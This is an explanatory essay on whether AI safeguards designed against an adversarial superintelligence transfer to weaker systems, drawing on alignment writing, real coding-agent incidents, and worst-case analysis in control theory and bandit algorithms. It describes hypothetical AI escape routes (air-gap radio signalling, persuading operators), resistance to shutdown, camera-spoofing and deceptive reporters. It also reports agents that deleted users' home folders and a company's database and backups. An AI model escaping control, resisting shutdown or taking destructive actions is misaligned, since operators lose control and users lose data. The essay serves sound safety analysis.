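# Do safeguards designed against adversarial superintelligence transfer to weaker, non-adversarial systems?

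## The assumption that worst-case safety covers easier cases

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of its theory is about superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, and much of that theory assumes the superintelligence works against the people who run it. Part of the appeal of planning for this case is the assumption that any safeguard strong enough for such an opponent will also work for a weaker system that merely makes mistakes. Work on the hardest problem would then cover the easier ones too. If the assumption is wrong, a developer could have a strong defence against a danger that has not arrived and a poor one against accidents that already happen.

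In *Non-adversarial principle*, an article on the alignment theory website Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, describes two ways a superintelligence might get around operators who keep its computers off the Internet. It might time its memory accesses so that the circuits emit a mobile-phone signal, or it might persuade an operator to let it out. He adds that the routes to worry about are the ones nobody has thought to write down.

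In the other case, which is real, OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, deleted some of its users' personal files in July 2026. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, explained that the model, GPT-5.6, had tried to create a temporary folder by redefining HOME, the setting programs use to find a user's own files, and had deleted the home folder instead by an "honest mistake" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This happened mostly to users who had given the assistant full access and were running it without a sandbox (a walled-off area of the computer) or automatic review. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare and promised extra safeguards. The problem is not limited to OpenAI. In April a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 erased the database of PocketOS, a maker of software for car rental firms,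 and then the backups. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) put the resulting outage at more than 30 hours.

A *safeguard* is any design feature, procedure or policy that limits the harm an AI system does. Examples are the lack of an Internet connection in the first case and the sandbox that the Codex users ran without. An *adversarial system* searches for ways to defeat its safeguards, whether or not anyone intended it to. An *ordinary system* is weaker and can fail through error, misunderstanding or misuse, but it does not search for ways around its safeguards. By Sottiaux's account, Codex was an ordinary system when it deleted those files, though researchers dispute how well that description fits present AI in general. Moving from the superintelligence to the coding assistant changes both how capable the system is and whether it searches for ways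 around its safeguards.

A *threat model* is the set of systems, faults or attackers that a safeguard is designed to withstand. A *worst-case guarantee* is a bound on harm that holds for every member of that set, unlike a statement about how often things go wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, includes both worst-case and frequency figures. For jailbreaks, which are prompts people write to get round a model's training to refuse, OpenAI reports a "worst-case defender success rate", and it used over 700,000 hours of chip time to search for jailbreaks that work universally. For harassment in everyday chats, it reports an expected frequency of about 8.6 violations per 100,000 turns of conversation. Neither figure is a guarantee, but the jailbreak figure concerns the best attack testers could mount, while the harassment figure is an average across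 the product's users. OpenAI tests separately for accidental destruction of data by checking whether the model can finish a task without overwriting a user's changes.

With these terms the attractive thought becomes a definite claim: a safeguard good enough for the hardest case is good enough for every easier case. This is the *monotonicity assumption*. Behind it lies an inequality, that an average can be no worse than the worst case, which gives the assumption much of its air of obviousness. (The phrase "worst-case AI safety" also has an unrelated use. In *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* it means work to avoid particularly bad outcomes, as opposed to work on aligning AI with human values.)

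### What people have proposed for superintelligence

Isolation is the most familiar proposal. Operators can keep the machine off every network (an air gap) and put it inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. In Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky describes a more extreme version, a machine that reports only on what is provable in standard set theory and emits only 20 bits, at set times. He would not be sure that even this machine was safe. The sandbox around a coding assistant is the same idea on a small scale, which is part of why it seems natural to expect a lesson about superintelligence to apply to coding assistants too.

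A reliable off-switch is harder to design than it sounds. An AI told to fetch coffee can't do so once it has been switched off, so if it is capable enough, it has a reason to prevent that. The same is true of almost any other task. Attempts to fix this tend to create new problems. If designers make the AI value having a switch, it will want the switch to exist but nobody to press it. If they make it want the button pressed whenever people want to press it, it has a reason to influence what people want. If they make it want to shut down after the button is pressed, it may first build a second agent to fetch the coffee.

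Difficulties like these led theorists towards AI designs that accept correction, a property they call corrigibility. Such an AI would suspend itself when it noticed that it had gained an ability nobody had approved. It could also plan from a list of approved kinds of action, so that new options stay unused until someone approves them, whereas a list of forbidden actions would leave every new option open.

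Limits on who may build such systems, or how fast, constrain developers rather than the systems themselves. Some people in the field doubt that these limits would last long. Paul Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he judges that even dramatic evidence of danger would probably not delay uncontrollable AI by four years.

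### Why assume the worst?

People who recommend worst-case thinking about AI can have at least six different reasons for it, and the reasons are easy to run together.

Safeguards against an adversarial AI have to work when the AI is optimising against them. Suppose ten clever people check every action that a misaligned AI proposes. The AI will probably find a harmful action that all ten miss, even if such actions are a tiny share of the possible ones, because it is looking for exactly those. Closing most of the gaps therefore achieves little once such a model is running. The share of bad models matters much more during training, because gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by adjusting its numbers step by step to reduce its errors, does not search for harmful models. If half of the models it might find were aligned, a developer would have an even chance of getting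 an aligned one.

Other reasons for focusing on the worst case concern where to direct effort. In one simple model, the chance of a good outcome follows an S-shaped curve as alignment work accumulates, and the curve is steepest where the odds are even. Someone who thinks the odds of catastrophe are well below a half should therefore work on worlds that are worse than expected. The reverse holds for someone who thinks they are well above a half, so the model is not a general argument for pessimism. There may also be many separate, improbable failures, any one of which would prevent a good outcome, and in that case someone should work on preventing each of them. People's plans are also usually too optimistic.

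None of these five reasons depends on the monotonicity assumption. The sixth does, and it is modeled on cryptography. The inventors of public-key cryptography asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read every message between them. Usually nobody is listening, but this pessimistic threat model was simple and convenient, and a method that defeats the eavesdropper also works when there is none. On this view, solutions carry over from pessimistic assumptions to easier situations, but not from optimistic assumptions to harder ones. Alignment researchers reason in the same way when they develop a training scheme as though they had no tools for reading a network's internals. They expect to have some such tools but would rather the scheme did not depend on them.

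Calling the scenario far-fetched can reveal which reason someone is relying on. A person who believes that an AI is optimising against us has to deny that it is far-fetched, because the optimisation is what makes strange events likely. The cryptographer can agree that it is far-fetched and still plan for it.

Cryptographers also have to choose what to be pessimistic about. A machine learning researcher cannot assume the worst about everything, because then nothing learned from past data would help with the next case. So a worst-case analysis always assumes the worst about some chosen things and makes ordinary assumptions about the rest.

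### Algorithms with no failure story

Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) describes a method based on something close to the cryptographer's attitude. He looks for a training algorithm for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in "egregious misalignment", his name for an AI that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. The story does not have to be likely. If it contradicts nothing we know about the world, he rejects the algorithm and starts on another. He also rejects uncompetitive algorithms, so one that is safe but useless fails.

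Christiano's simplest example is training on human judgments. An AI predicts what a set of cameras will show after each plan it might carry out, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for plans with highly rated videos. If the AI understands the world better than the raters do, it could find a plan that takes over the cameras and shows a pleasing fiction, which could look better than any real future. Christiano thought this was pretty likely to happen eventually, but he did not need to know when or whether it would.

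*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned the procedure into a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". An AI guards a diamond in a vault, and the builder wants it to answer truthfully when someone asks whether the diamond is still there. The builder proposes training a question-answering component, the reporter, on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, hoping it will stay honest in harder ones. The breaker describes a reporter that has instead learned to say what a person watching the video would believe. This reporter behaves identically to an honest one in training, so nothing ensures that training finds the honest one, and the builder needs a new proposal.

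Christiano and colleagues hold algorithms to this standard partly for convenience. Inventing one failure story is quicker than finding out how a trained network behaves, and a toy example is enough to rule out a proposal. Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy that survives this test at 25–50%. The researchers also fear that methods that work on human-level AI will stop working soon after AI passes that level, with no time to develop new ones. They therefore want strategies that work however far developers scale up their models and whatever the models learn.

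Christiano wants safety to carry over from present AI to much stronger AI. He relies much less on it carrying over to weaker systems. He says that a failure story does not count if it depends on the model being too weak, since nobody needs to solve alignment for models that cannot speak or roughly understand what people want. Egregious misalignment is also a narrow category. A model that deletes the wrong folder by mistake has not deceived or resisted anyone, so the Codex deletions would not count against an algorithm in Christiano's game.

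By August 2026 he was presenting the work as a backup plan. In *Returning to ARC* he guesses there is a 20–30% chance that, before AI is broadly superhuman, existing methods will no longer be able to get competitive work out of an AI without the AI taking over. He calls ARC's approach the most promising backup for that case. ARC's technical programme now mixes worst-case and average-case reasoning. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, its main principle has an average-case form, and ARC plans to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train until the estimate is acceptably small. The estimator, however, has to be adversarially robust.

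### Safe even with unlimited power

Yudkowsky's standard is in one way stricter. Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* considers an AI that suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. If the AI would then do something terrible, the article says, its designers should treat that as a bug now, however unlikely the AI is ever to have such power.

The argument is by analogy with rocket software. If NASA engineers found that their code would crash, and the engines explode, when four planets lined up, they would conclude that the program had a serious bug, even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years. They would reason that correct software does not blow up the rocket, and that a program that does so in one odd situation is mishandling some more general one. Arbital's real example is OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers treat every crash, however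 exotic, as a security flaw.

A cryptographer reasons that the hard situation includes the easy ones, whereas Yudkowsky treats failure in the extreme situation as a sign that the design is wrong in general. He therefore advises that designers may guess at what an AI cannot do, but should not make its safety depend on the guess. For example, a plan in which programmers watch for jumps in ability and press a pause button assumes that no jump will happen faster than a programmer can react, so he would rather have the AI notice the jump and pause itself. The test covers only increases in capability. Robustness to scaling down, which is whether a scheme still works when the AI is less capable than its designers expected, is a separate property.

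Christiano was only partly persuaded. In comments on the test, he considered an AI with many parts, only one of which becomes omniscient. He thought safety in that case would be nice to have but was ambitious, and he did not expect large gaps between the parts to develop unnoticed. He also thought that if engineers can say fairly precisely how large a gap is tolerable, asking why they trust the actual gap to be smaller is a weak objection. Yudkowsky replied that a good design would detect a part getting too far ahead and suspend it.

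Christiano also did not accept that the analogy with security goes as far as Yudkowsky takes it. Commenting on Arbital's longer treatment, he called it defensible to assume that a system built to maximise something might maximise it very well, but much more speculative to assume that any impressive use of gradient descent might produce a malicious superintelligence.

### Barriers as the fallback

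The omnipotence test is part of a broader rule, the non-adversarial principle, under which the operators and the AI should never come into conflict. A designer planning an off-switch should first consider how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only later how to guard it. Similarly, designers should aim for an AI that would do nothing on the Internet even if it got access, and still leave it unconnected.

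Yudkowsky compares the air gap to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor. Engineers build the shell in case the core melts down, but they don't plan to let the core melt and rely on the shell to contain it. Similarly, he thinks that if an AI tries to escape, its designers should be astonished and look for the assumption that failed. He thinks it is already a mistake to run an AI that searches for a way to escape, even if it finds none.

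Yudkowsky hardly uses the monotonicity assumption for barriers. The assumption starts from a safeguard good enough for the hardest case, and he thinks that people cannot build such a barrier, or could not know it if they had. Arbital distinguishes security against a little brother, against a major government and against a superintelligence, and calls the last unobtainable. He still gives barriers a role as a second line of defense, against an AI with what he calls realistic amounts of power. The first line is an AI designed to have no motive for doing harm, and he describes how to build one as a major open problem.

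He also limits the space-probe standard to software that has to work the first time and whose failure would be catastrophic, such as the code that moves a reactor's control rods, and above all advanced AI. A team writing a word processor that nobody uses for anything critical might reasonably wait for a customer to complain before fixing a rare bug.

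## When the inference is valid

Part of the monotonicity assumption can be proved. Let h(s, x) be the harm from system x under safeguard s, and let X be the set of systems in the threat model. Harm can be measured in dollars, hours of lost work or the probability of a disaster, provided the unit stays the same throughout. If h(s, x) ≤ e for every x in X, then the harm is at most e for any single system in X and for the average over X, whatever the weights p(x).

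The proof takes two lines:

1. Any one system in X is among those for which h(s, x) ≤ e.
2. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so Σ p(x) h(s, x) ≤ Σ p(x) e = e.

The converse fails because average harm can be low even when one system does great harm. If the average harm is 1, one system in a hundred may do harm of 100 while the rest do none. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, relies on this asymmetry to defend the cryptographers' habit of assuming an eavesdropper.

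The inference depends on the bound holding for every system in the threat model, and weaker evidence does not transfer in the same way. If a safeguard keeps harm below e for only 99% of the threat model, the coding assistant that somebody wants to release could be in the other 1%. Testing has a similar limit, since it covers only the attacks that the testers found.

The theorem does not mention "easier" systems. People who rely on monotonicity often start with the most capable schemer they can imagine and reason down to weaker systems. That is valid only if the schemer does the most harm of any system in X *under the safeguard in question*, and which system does the most harm can change with the safeguard. Similarly, which list is hardest to sort depends on the algorithm. Insertion sort, which slots each item into place among the items before it, makes 999 comparisons for a list of 1,000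 items that is already in order. A simple version of quicksort, which splits the list around its first item and repeats the process on each part, makes about 11,000 comparisons for a typical shuffled list. For the list already in order, which looks easiest, it makes 499,500, the most it can make for any list of that length.

### What the proof takes for granted

A developer can use the theorem to draw conclusions about an actual coding assistant only if three conditions hold, and the proof does not establish any of them. The threat model must include the assistant (membership), the harm in the bound must be the harm that matters (same harm), and the safeguard as built and used must be the one that was analysed (same safeguard).

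If a safeguard's analysis allows the system to produce any output, it also covers an ordinary system's mistakes. Analyses in cryptography cover ordinary behavior almost automatically, because an eavesdropper who may do anything with the messages may also ignore them. Similarly, a missing network cable restricts error-prone programs as well as adversarial ones.

Many arguments about AI assume an adversary that has a goal and pursues it competently. For example, a developer might argue that a model will not destroy data because it would be caught and shut down. This might restrain a schemer, but Codex deleted its users' home folders even though it had nothing to gain from doing so. If a threat model covers only systems that respond sensibly to incentives, it leaves out systems that blunder, no matter how clever the systems it covers are.

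An analysis that assumes the worst about most things can fail in the same way if its other assumptions are wrong. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher whose doctoral thesis was about worst-case assumptions, once designed a method that made a minimal set of statistical assumptions and assumed the worst about everything else. He says it was far too brittle in practice because the statistical assumptions were unreasonable.

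The same-harm condition is easier to overlook, because a bound on catastrophe can seem to cover lesser harms too. Alignment researchers distinguish high-stakes settings, where a single action could be disastrous, from low-stakes ones, where no single action matters much. The essay *low vs high stakes alignment* argues that the high-stakes problem isn't necessarily strictly harder, because it requires only that no particular action cause something really bad. It doesn't cover damage that builds up over many small steps. A coding agent could meet a high-stakes bound and still make a company's software a little worse every day.

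Inaction raises the same difficulty. David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, has proposed AI systems whose plans come with a formal proof that they satisfy a written specification. In *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, he says the most likely failure is paralysis, where the AI does nothing. He thinks such systems could still do some valuable jobs, such as running robots that install solar panels without hurting animals or irreversibly altering buildings, and that talk to people only through a tightly structured script. Joe Collman replied that even a limit of one catastrophe per millennium might not help much, because most ways of avoiding what the specification defines as catastrophe could be highly undesirable in ways it leaves out. If h counts only catastrophes, an idle machine gets the best possible score, zero, even though it is useless to the customer who paid for it.

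The Codex deletions also illustrate the same-safeguard condition. A sandbox's guarantees apply only to programs running inside it, and most of the affected users were running Codex without one. They had replaced s with another arrangement s′, and a bound on h(s, x) does not limit h(s′, x).

Formal proofs have a subtler version of this problem, because they apply to a mathematical description of a machine and its surroundings. If the description is inaccurate, the guarantee can fail even if nobody has switched anything off. davidad used to object to proofs about real-world effects for this reason. He now thinks people could plausibly make good enough descriptions, though he put the chance of his own programme working in time at only about 30%.

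### Meeting a bound and minimising the worst case

If all three conditions hold, the developer knows that the ordinary system will do harm of at most e, but not whether the safeguard is worth having. That depends partly on how the developer chose it. A developer using worst-case reasoning can fix a tolerable e and accept any safeguard that stays within it, or use minimax design, choosing the s that minimizes the largest value of h(s, x) over the threat model. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Minimax* describes the resulting value as the least of the losses that decision making cannot prevent, but that loss can still be enormous.

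Steinhardt drew this distinction in the discussion under Shlegeris's post. He wrote that the minimax solution might be easier to find, but that people want an acceptable solution, and he expected the minimax one to be unacceptably bad in most cases. He accepted the theorem and stated a version of it himself, that anything acceptable in the worst case is also acceptable on average. But he objected that in machine learning, usually nothing is acceptable in the worst case.

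He based this on the "no free lunch" theorems. According to AISafety.info's *what are the no free lunch theorems*, every learning algorithm does equally well on average over all possible learning tasks, so an algorithm that beats chance on some sequences must do worse than chance on others. davidad read the theorems in a different but compatible way. He thought they made worst-case *optimality* trivial, since even brute-force search achieves it, but that meeting a good enough worst-case standard is typically still out of reach in machine learning.

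A method designed for the worst case can keep its guarantee in an easier setting and still perform badly there. *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1995) describes a forecaster who announces a probability of rain, p, each morning and loses |p − y| points that evening, where y is 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not. The paper makes no assumptions about the weather, so an adversary could make it rain whenever p is at most ½ and keep it dry otherwise. The forecaster would then lose at least half a point a day. Announcing ½ every morning loses exactly half a point a day in any weather, so it is the minimax forecast, though it takes no skill. The guarantee still holds in a desert where it never rains, but the forecast loses 182.5 points a year there, while a forecaster who learned from experience would lose almost none. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues call a naive worst-case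 analysis "fruitless".

A commenter answering a question from .CLI in *CLI's Shortform* disagrees with Steinhardt that the minimax solution would be unacceptable, assuming people have specified their values perfectly. The weather game is evidence against this, because its scoring rule captures everything the forecaster cares about and the minimax forecast is still useless. The forecast is useless because the threat model includes every possible sequence of wet and dry days, and in the vast majority of them the past doesn't help predict the future.

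Someone replied to Steinhardt that the answer depends on how the goal is defined. Good predictions are impossible in the worst case, but it is reasonable to demand low *regret*, meaning a loss not much greater than that of the best available alternative. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had proved that low regret is achievable in their game. With N experts and ℓ days, one of their algorithms loses at most √(ℓ ln(N+1)/2) + log₂(N+1)/2 points more than the best expert, regardless of the weather. For ten experts and 1,000 days, this is about 36 points. If one of the ten always predicts a dry day, the algorithm loses at most about 36 points in the desert, while the forecaster who always says ½ loses 500.

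Worst-case reasoning can be useful if people choose the right quantity to bound. The theorem applies to regret as well as to harm, but then only the regret bound transfers. Regret measures how much worse the algorithm does than the best expert, so if all ten experts are hopeless, the algorithm may be hopeless too. The person who replied to Steinhardt hoped that building a robot that doesn't deliberately murder its owner would be a similarly sensible worst-case goal, but left open whether anyone could achieve it.

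### Safe enough, and still the wrong choice

Minimax design can sacrifice performance without improving the worst case. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to planning under uncertainty about how the world works, gives an example with two policies scored on two objectives, where higher is better. One policy scores 1 on both, and the other scores 1 and 2. Both have a worst score of 1, so a planner who looks only at the worst score may pick either, although the second policy is clearly better. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) recommends comparing tied solutions in scenarios other than the worst one.

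*Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (2020) studies problems where some decisions can wait until more is known, and reports that the large majority of solution techniques optimize only for the worst case. It also tests solutions that can't be improved in one scenario without doing worse in another. In its experiments on where to site facilities, these solutions performed significantly better outside the worst case and no worse in it.

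Breaking ties helps only when policies have the same worst-case score. The planning example also has a policy that scores ½ and 4, which worst-case optimisation never selects because its lower score, ½, is less than 1. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much the planner cares about each objective.

Safeguards can pose the same choice. The figures in this table are invented, purely for illustration, and lower numbers are better:

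| Safeguard | Harm with an adversarial system | Harm with an ordinary system |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 10 | 4 |
| B | 100 | 1 |

For example, under A a person might approve every action, while under B the system works freely and people restore files from backups when something goes wrong. An adversarial system can corrupt the backups, which explains the 100. An ordinary system rarely touches the backups, and restoring a file undoes most of its mistakes, including some that a tired approver would have let through.

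A's worst-case harm is 10, and this bound transfers to ordinary systems, where A's harm is 4. Minimax design also selects A, because B's worst-case harm is 100. But a company that runs only ordinary systems would suffer four times as much harm with A as with B. A can therefore be safe enough for the company's coding assistant and still be the wrong safeguard for it, and the theorem supports only the first claim. A company unsure which kind of system it has would also need to know how likely each kind is.

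Computer science has a real pair of this sort, with running time in place of harm. Linear programming means maximizing a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. George Dantzig's simplex method, from the 1940s, solves such problems quickly in practice, but its running time grows exponentially on some specially built ones. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan showed that another algorithm, the ellipsoid method, always finishes in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. That guarantee covers everyday problems too, but on those the ellipsoid method is still too slow to compete with simplex. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020) calls this perhaps the most famous failure of worst-case analysis, because judging the two methods by their worst cases would lead people to choose the one that is slower in practice.

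Averaging over the threat model does not automatically fix this. Karl Heinz Borgwardt proved that a version of the simplex method is fast on average when the constraints are drawn at random from certain symmetrical distributions. *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* calls such analyses significant accomplishments but doubts whether they reveal what happens on typical inputs, since the problems people solve needn't resemble random ones. Similarly, the AI system we are about to release may be quite different from the average member of the threat model, even when one bound covers both.

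More generally, worst-case and average-case reasoning can favour different designs. Randomness can help in the worst case, but as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained in a debate with Yudkowsky reprinted in *Can noise have power?*, it never helps on average when the distribution of inputs is fixed. A random strategy is a mixture of fixed ones, and at least one of those does as well on average as the mixture.

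Suppose a reviewer can check only one of an AI's ten daily jobs. The database job goes wrong on 5% of days and each of the others on 0.5%. Always checking the database job catches just over half of the ordinary errors, but an adversarial system that knew the reviewer's habit would do its damage in another job. Checking a job at random catches, on average, a tenth of either the ordinary errors or the deliberate damage, which is better against the adversary but much worse against the errors.

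### When the safeguard does harm of its own

So far A's bound has held for the ordinary system, even where A was a poor choice. It fails once the count includes harm that A itself causes. For example, a half-finished database update might wait overnight for someone to approve the next step, leaving customers unable to reach their records until morning. If accidents like this add 8 to A's harm with an ordinary system, the total is 12, above the supposed maximum of 10.

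The theorem still holds, because the 10 counted only harm done by the AI, whereas the customers also care about harm done by the safeguard. If the same accidents would happen with an adversarial system, A's true worst case was always 18, and anyone who had counted them could have proved a bound of 18 that does transfer. If they happen only in ordinary use, perhaps because nobody lets an AI they suspect near customers' records, then the ordinary system is the worst case for A.

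Cost alone breaks none of the three conditions, since an expensive safeguard can provide its guarantee and still not be worth the money. The membership condition breaks when a controller withstands the disturbances its designers planned for but fails under others, or when an image classifier trained to resist tiny changes to pixels is given foggy images. A filter that refuses harmless requests may still keep dangerous answers within its guaranteed limit, but it breaks the same-harm condition if people need those requests answered. A security measure that causes accidents also breaks that condition. People who work around an irritating safeguard break the same-safeguard condition. If a safeguard relies on the AI to understand an instruction or notice its own errors, an AI too weak to do so falls outside the threat model, even if its intentions are harmless.

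## What worst-case design costs when there is no adversary

In the invented example above, safeguard A stayed within its bound with an ordinary system and still did four times as much harm as B. The *price of robustness* is the performance that a design gives up in ordinary conditions because its designer prepared for the worst. Researchers have calculated this price for controllers that steer machines, for algorithms that choose between options, and for decisions based on forecasts. In these problems the worst-case guarantee does cover the ordinary case, so what remains to settle is how much it costs. (Image classifiers trained to resist an attacker pay a similar price, in accuracy on ordinary pictures.)

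### Random gusts and the worst gust

A *controller* is a rule that turns measurements of a machine into actions. An autopilot, for example, reads an aircraft's speed and pitch and moves its control surfaces. A *disturbance* is an outside push that the controller doesn't choose, such as a gust of wind. Engineers often use the model

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t,

where x_t is how far the machine is from its intended state at time t, u_t is the controller's action, w_t is the disturbance, and the matrices A and B describe the machine. The controller is worse the further the machine strays and the more effort it spends on correcting it:

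cost = Σ (x_tᵀ Q x_t + u_tᵀ R u_t).

The designer chooses the matrices Q and R, which set how much each kind of deviation and effort matters.

Two classic methods of choosing a controller K make different assumptions about the disturbances. *H2 control* assumes they are random, with known statistics, and picks the K with the lowest expected cost. *H∞ control* (read "H-infinity") assumes nothing about them except that their total energy, Σ|w_t|², is finite. It picks the K that minimizes

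max over w of cost(K, w) / Σ|w_t|².

Designers divide by the energy because a large enough gust would make any controller's cost enormous. A bound on this ratio also holds for random noise. (It covers disturbances, not small errors in the controller's own settings, which can make some controllers fail.)

Any disturbance is a mixture of slow and fast oscillations, and a controller may suppress some frequencies better than others. H2 control minimizes the disturbance's average effect over all frequencies. H∞ control minimizes the peak effect, so reducing the effect at any other frequency does not improve the H∞ objective.

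*Regret-Optimal LQR Control* (Sabag, Lale and colleagues, 2021) calculates both kinds of cost for standard test models. The table gives the results for a helicopter and a chemical reactor, and lower numbers are better. The paper proposes the regret-optimal controller. The clairvoyant controller knows every future disturbance, so nobody could build it.

| Controller | Helicopter, random noise | Helicopter, worst case | Reactor, random noise | Reactor, worst case |
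|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| H2 | 1.09 | 311 | 262 | 14,600 |
| H∞ | 131 | 131 | 4,400 | 4,360 |
| Regret-optimal | 71.9 | 161 | 3,380 | 5,300 |
| Clairvoyant | 0.40 | 89.9 | 51.8 | 2,050 |

On the helicopter, H∞ control cuts the worst-case cost by more than half, but its cost in random noise is 120 times that of H2 control. On the reactor, it cuts the worst-case cost by 70%, but its cost in random noise is 17 times as high. The tradeoff is least favorable on another model, an aircraft, where the worst-case cost falls by only a fifth and the cost in random noise rises 88-fold.

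(The reactor's H∞ controller seems to do worse on average than in its worst case, which should be impossible. The scales differ slightly. The random-noise figure adds up the cost of noise entering through every channel, while the worst-case figure allows one unit of disturbance energy in total. Comparisons within a column are unaffected.)

### Comparing with a controller that knows the future

Some of the worst-case cost is unavoidable. Even the clairvoyant controller has a cost of 89.9 under the helicopter's worst disturbance, although its cost in random noise is only 0.40. H∞ control treats a cost of 131 the same whether 90 of it was unavoidable or almost none of it was.

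Sabag and colleagues therefore minimize regret, the quantity that made the weather game manageable:

Regret(K) = max over w with energy at most 1 of [cost(K, w) − cost(clairvoyant, w)].

The controller is compared with the best possible sequence of actions, a much tougher standard than the best of ten experts in the weather game.

The solution is the H2 controller plus a correction. H2 control reacts only to the machine's present state, because past disturbances don't help predict future ones if each is independent. The correction uses the whole history of disturbances to approximate what the clairvoyant controller would do.

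Regret-optimal control works very well in some tests. On a randomly generated system, the regret-optimal controller's cost in random noise was 9.34, only 6% above H2 control's 8.85, and its peak was close to that of H∞ control. Sabag and colleagues also simulated a Boeing 747 at 40,000 feet. With purely random gusts, H2 control did best and the regret-optimal controller was comparable. When they added a small steady push, the regret-optimal controller did best. With a stronger push, H∞ control did best, the regret-optimal controller was close to it, and H2 control did poorly.

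The paper's results table is less encouraging than its description of regret-optimal control as the best of both worlds. In random noise, the regret-optimal controller has 66 times the control cost of H2 control on the helicopter and 13 times on the reactor. That is better than H∞ control but not close to optimal.

The average cost reported for the regret-optimal controller on the aircraft model, 18,800, is probably a mistake. It makes the controller look successful because it is close to the 16,100 reported for H2 control. But a regret-optimal controller's cost exceeds the clairvoyant controller's by almost the same amount at every frequency, so its average cost should be roughly the clairvoyant's average plus the regret. This estimate is close to the reported figure for the helicopter (0.4 + 72.3, against 71.9) and the reactor (52 + 3,320, against 3,380), but for the aircraft it gives about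 960,000.

The same near-constant excess explains why the performance loss without an adversary can stay so large. If the controller's excess over the clairvoyant one must reach about 72 at some frequency, reducing it at other frequencies does not lower the maximum, which is all the method minimizes. Regret minimization removes unavoidable losses from the comparison, but it is still a minimax method.

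A designer can reduce the performance loss further by guarding against a narrower range of disturbances. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret-Optimal Control in the Infinite-Horizon* (Kargin, Hajar and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that starts from a best guess about the statistics of the noise and guards only against statistics within a distance r of it. Roughly, r is the largest average shift per step, from the guessed noise to the true noise, that the method guards against. With r = 0 the method gives the H2 controller, and as r grows it approaches the regret-optimal one.

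They tested it on another chemical reactor model with r = 0.639. Its worst expected regret over all the noise statistics within that distance of the guess was 14.5% lower than that of either H2 or regret-optimal control, and 89.7% lower than that of H∞ control. But someone still has to choose r, and the guarantee doesn't hold if the real noise is further than r from the guess.

A clairvoyant controller with full information does at least as well as any other controller, whatever the disturbance. Hajar, Sabag and Hassibi (2023) point out in *Regret-Optimal Control under Partial Observability* that no controller has this property when it receives only noisy measurements of part of the machine. The designer then has to choose which imaginary controller to measure regret against, and what low regret means depends on that choice.

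### Choosing between slot machines

The controllers above follow a fixed formula. An algorithm that makes the same kind of choice many times can instead learn what sort of environment it is in, so it loses much less performance by guarding against the worst case.

Suppose a gambler faces K slot machines and plays one of them in each of T rounds. Each play loses between 0 and 1, and the gambler sees only the loss of the machine played, whereas the forecaster in the weather game could see how every expert had done. This is the *multi-armed bandit* problem. The gambler has to balance playing the machine that looks best against trying the others in case one is better. Regret is the gambler's expected loss minus the expected loss of always playing the best single machine.

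In a random environment, each machine has a fixed distribution of losses. In an adversarial one, an opponent who knows the gambler's algorithm sets the losses. The best achievable regret is very different in the two cases:

- against an adversary, it grows in proportion to √(KT)
- in a random environment, it grows in proportion to log T, multiplied by the sum of 1/Δ over the inferior machines, where Δ is how much more a machine loses per round than the best one.

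As the number of rounds T rises from 10,000 to 100 million, √T grows 100-fold while log T only doubles. Regret that grows as √T still becomes negligible per round, since √T/T shrinks towards zero. But a gambler who relied on a purely adversarial guarantee in a casino with ordinary machines would be accepting a much weaker guarantee than necessary.

Assuming that losses are random is also risky. Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019) explains the textbook algorithm for random environments, which calculates a range of plausible average losses for each machine and plays the one whose range reaches lowest. This works when a machine's past losses are a fair sample of its future ones. Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, built an environment where the best machine was always better by the same margin, but the general level of losses changed over time. A textbook-style algorithm and Thompson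 sampling, also a popular method, both kept playing worse machines, and their regret grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

An older way to handle both environments was to assume randomness, watch for evidence against it, and switch permanently to an adversarial algorithm if any appeared. This preserves the optimal rate in random environments, but against an adversary the regret is larger by a factor that grows with log T, where T is the number of rounds. The method also requires T to be known in advance.

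Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm, Tsallis-INF, does without a switch. In each round t it does the following:

1. It keeps an estimate L_i of the total loss machine i would have caused so far. When it plays a machine, it divides the observed loss by the probability it had of playing that machine. This compensates for the rounds it didn't see, so the estimate is right on average.
2. It plays machine i with probability 4 / (η(L_i − z))², where η = 2/√t and z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

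In a random environment, a machine that is worse by Δ per round has fallen behind by about Δt after t rounds. Putting this into the formula gives a probability of about

4 / ((4/t) × Δ²t²) = 1/(Δ²t).

If one machine loses half the time and another 60% of the time, the gap Δ is 0.1, and after 10,000 rounds the algorithm plays the worse machine about once in a hundred rounds. Each such play adds Δ to the regret on average, so the total regret over T rounds is roughly the sum of 1/(Δt), or (log T)/Δ. This is the best possible rate, because playing the worse machine less often would leave too great a risk of mistaking it for the better one.

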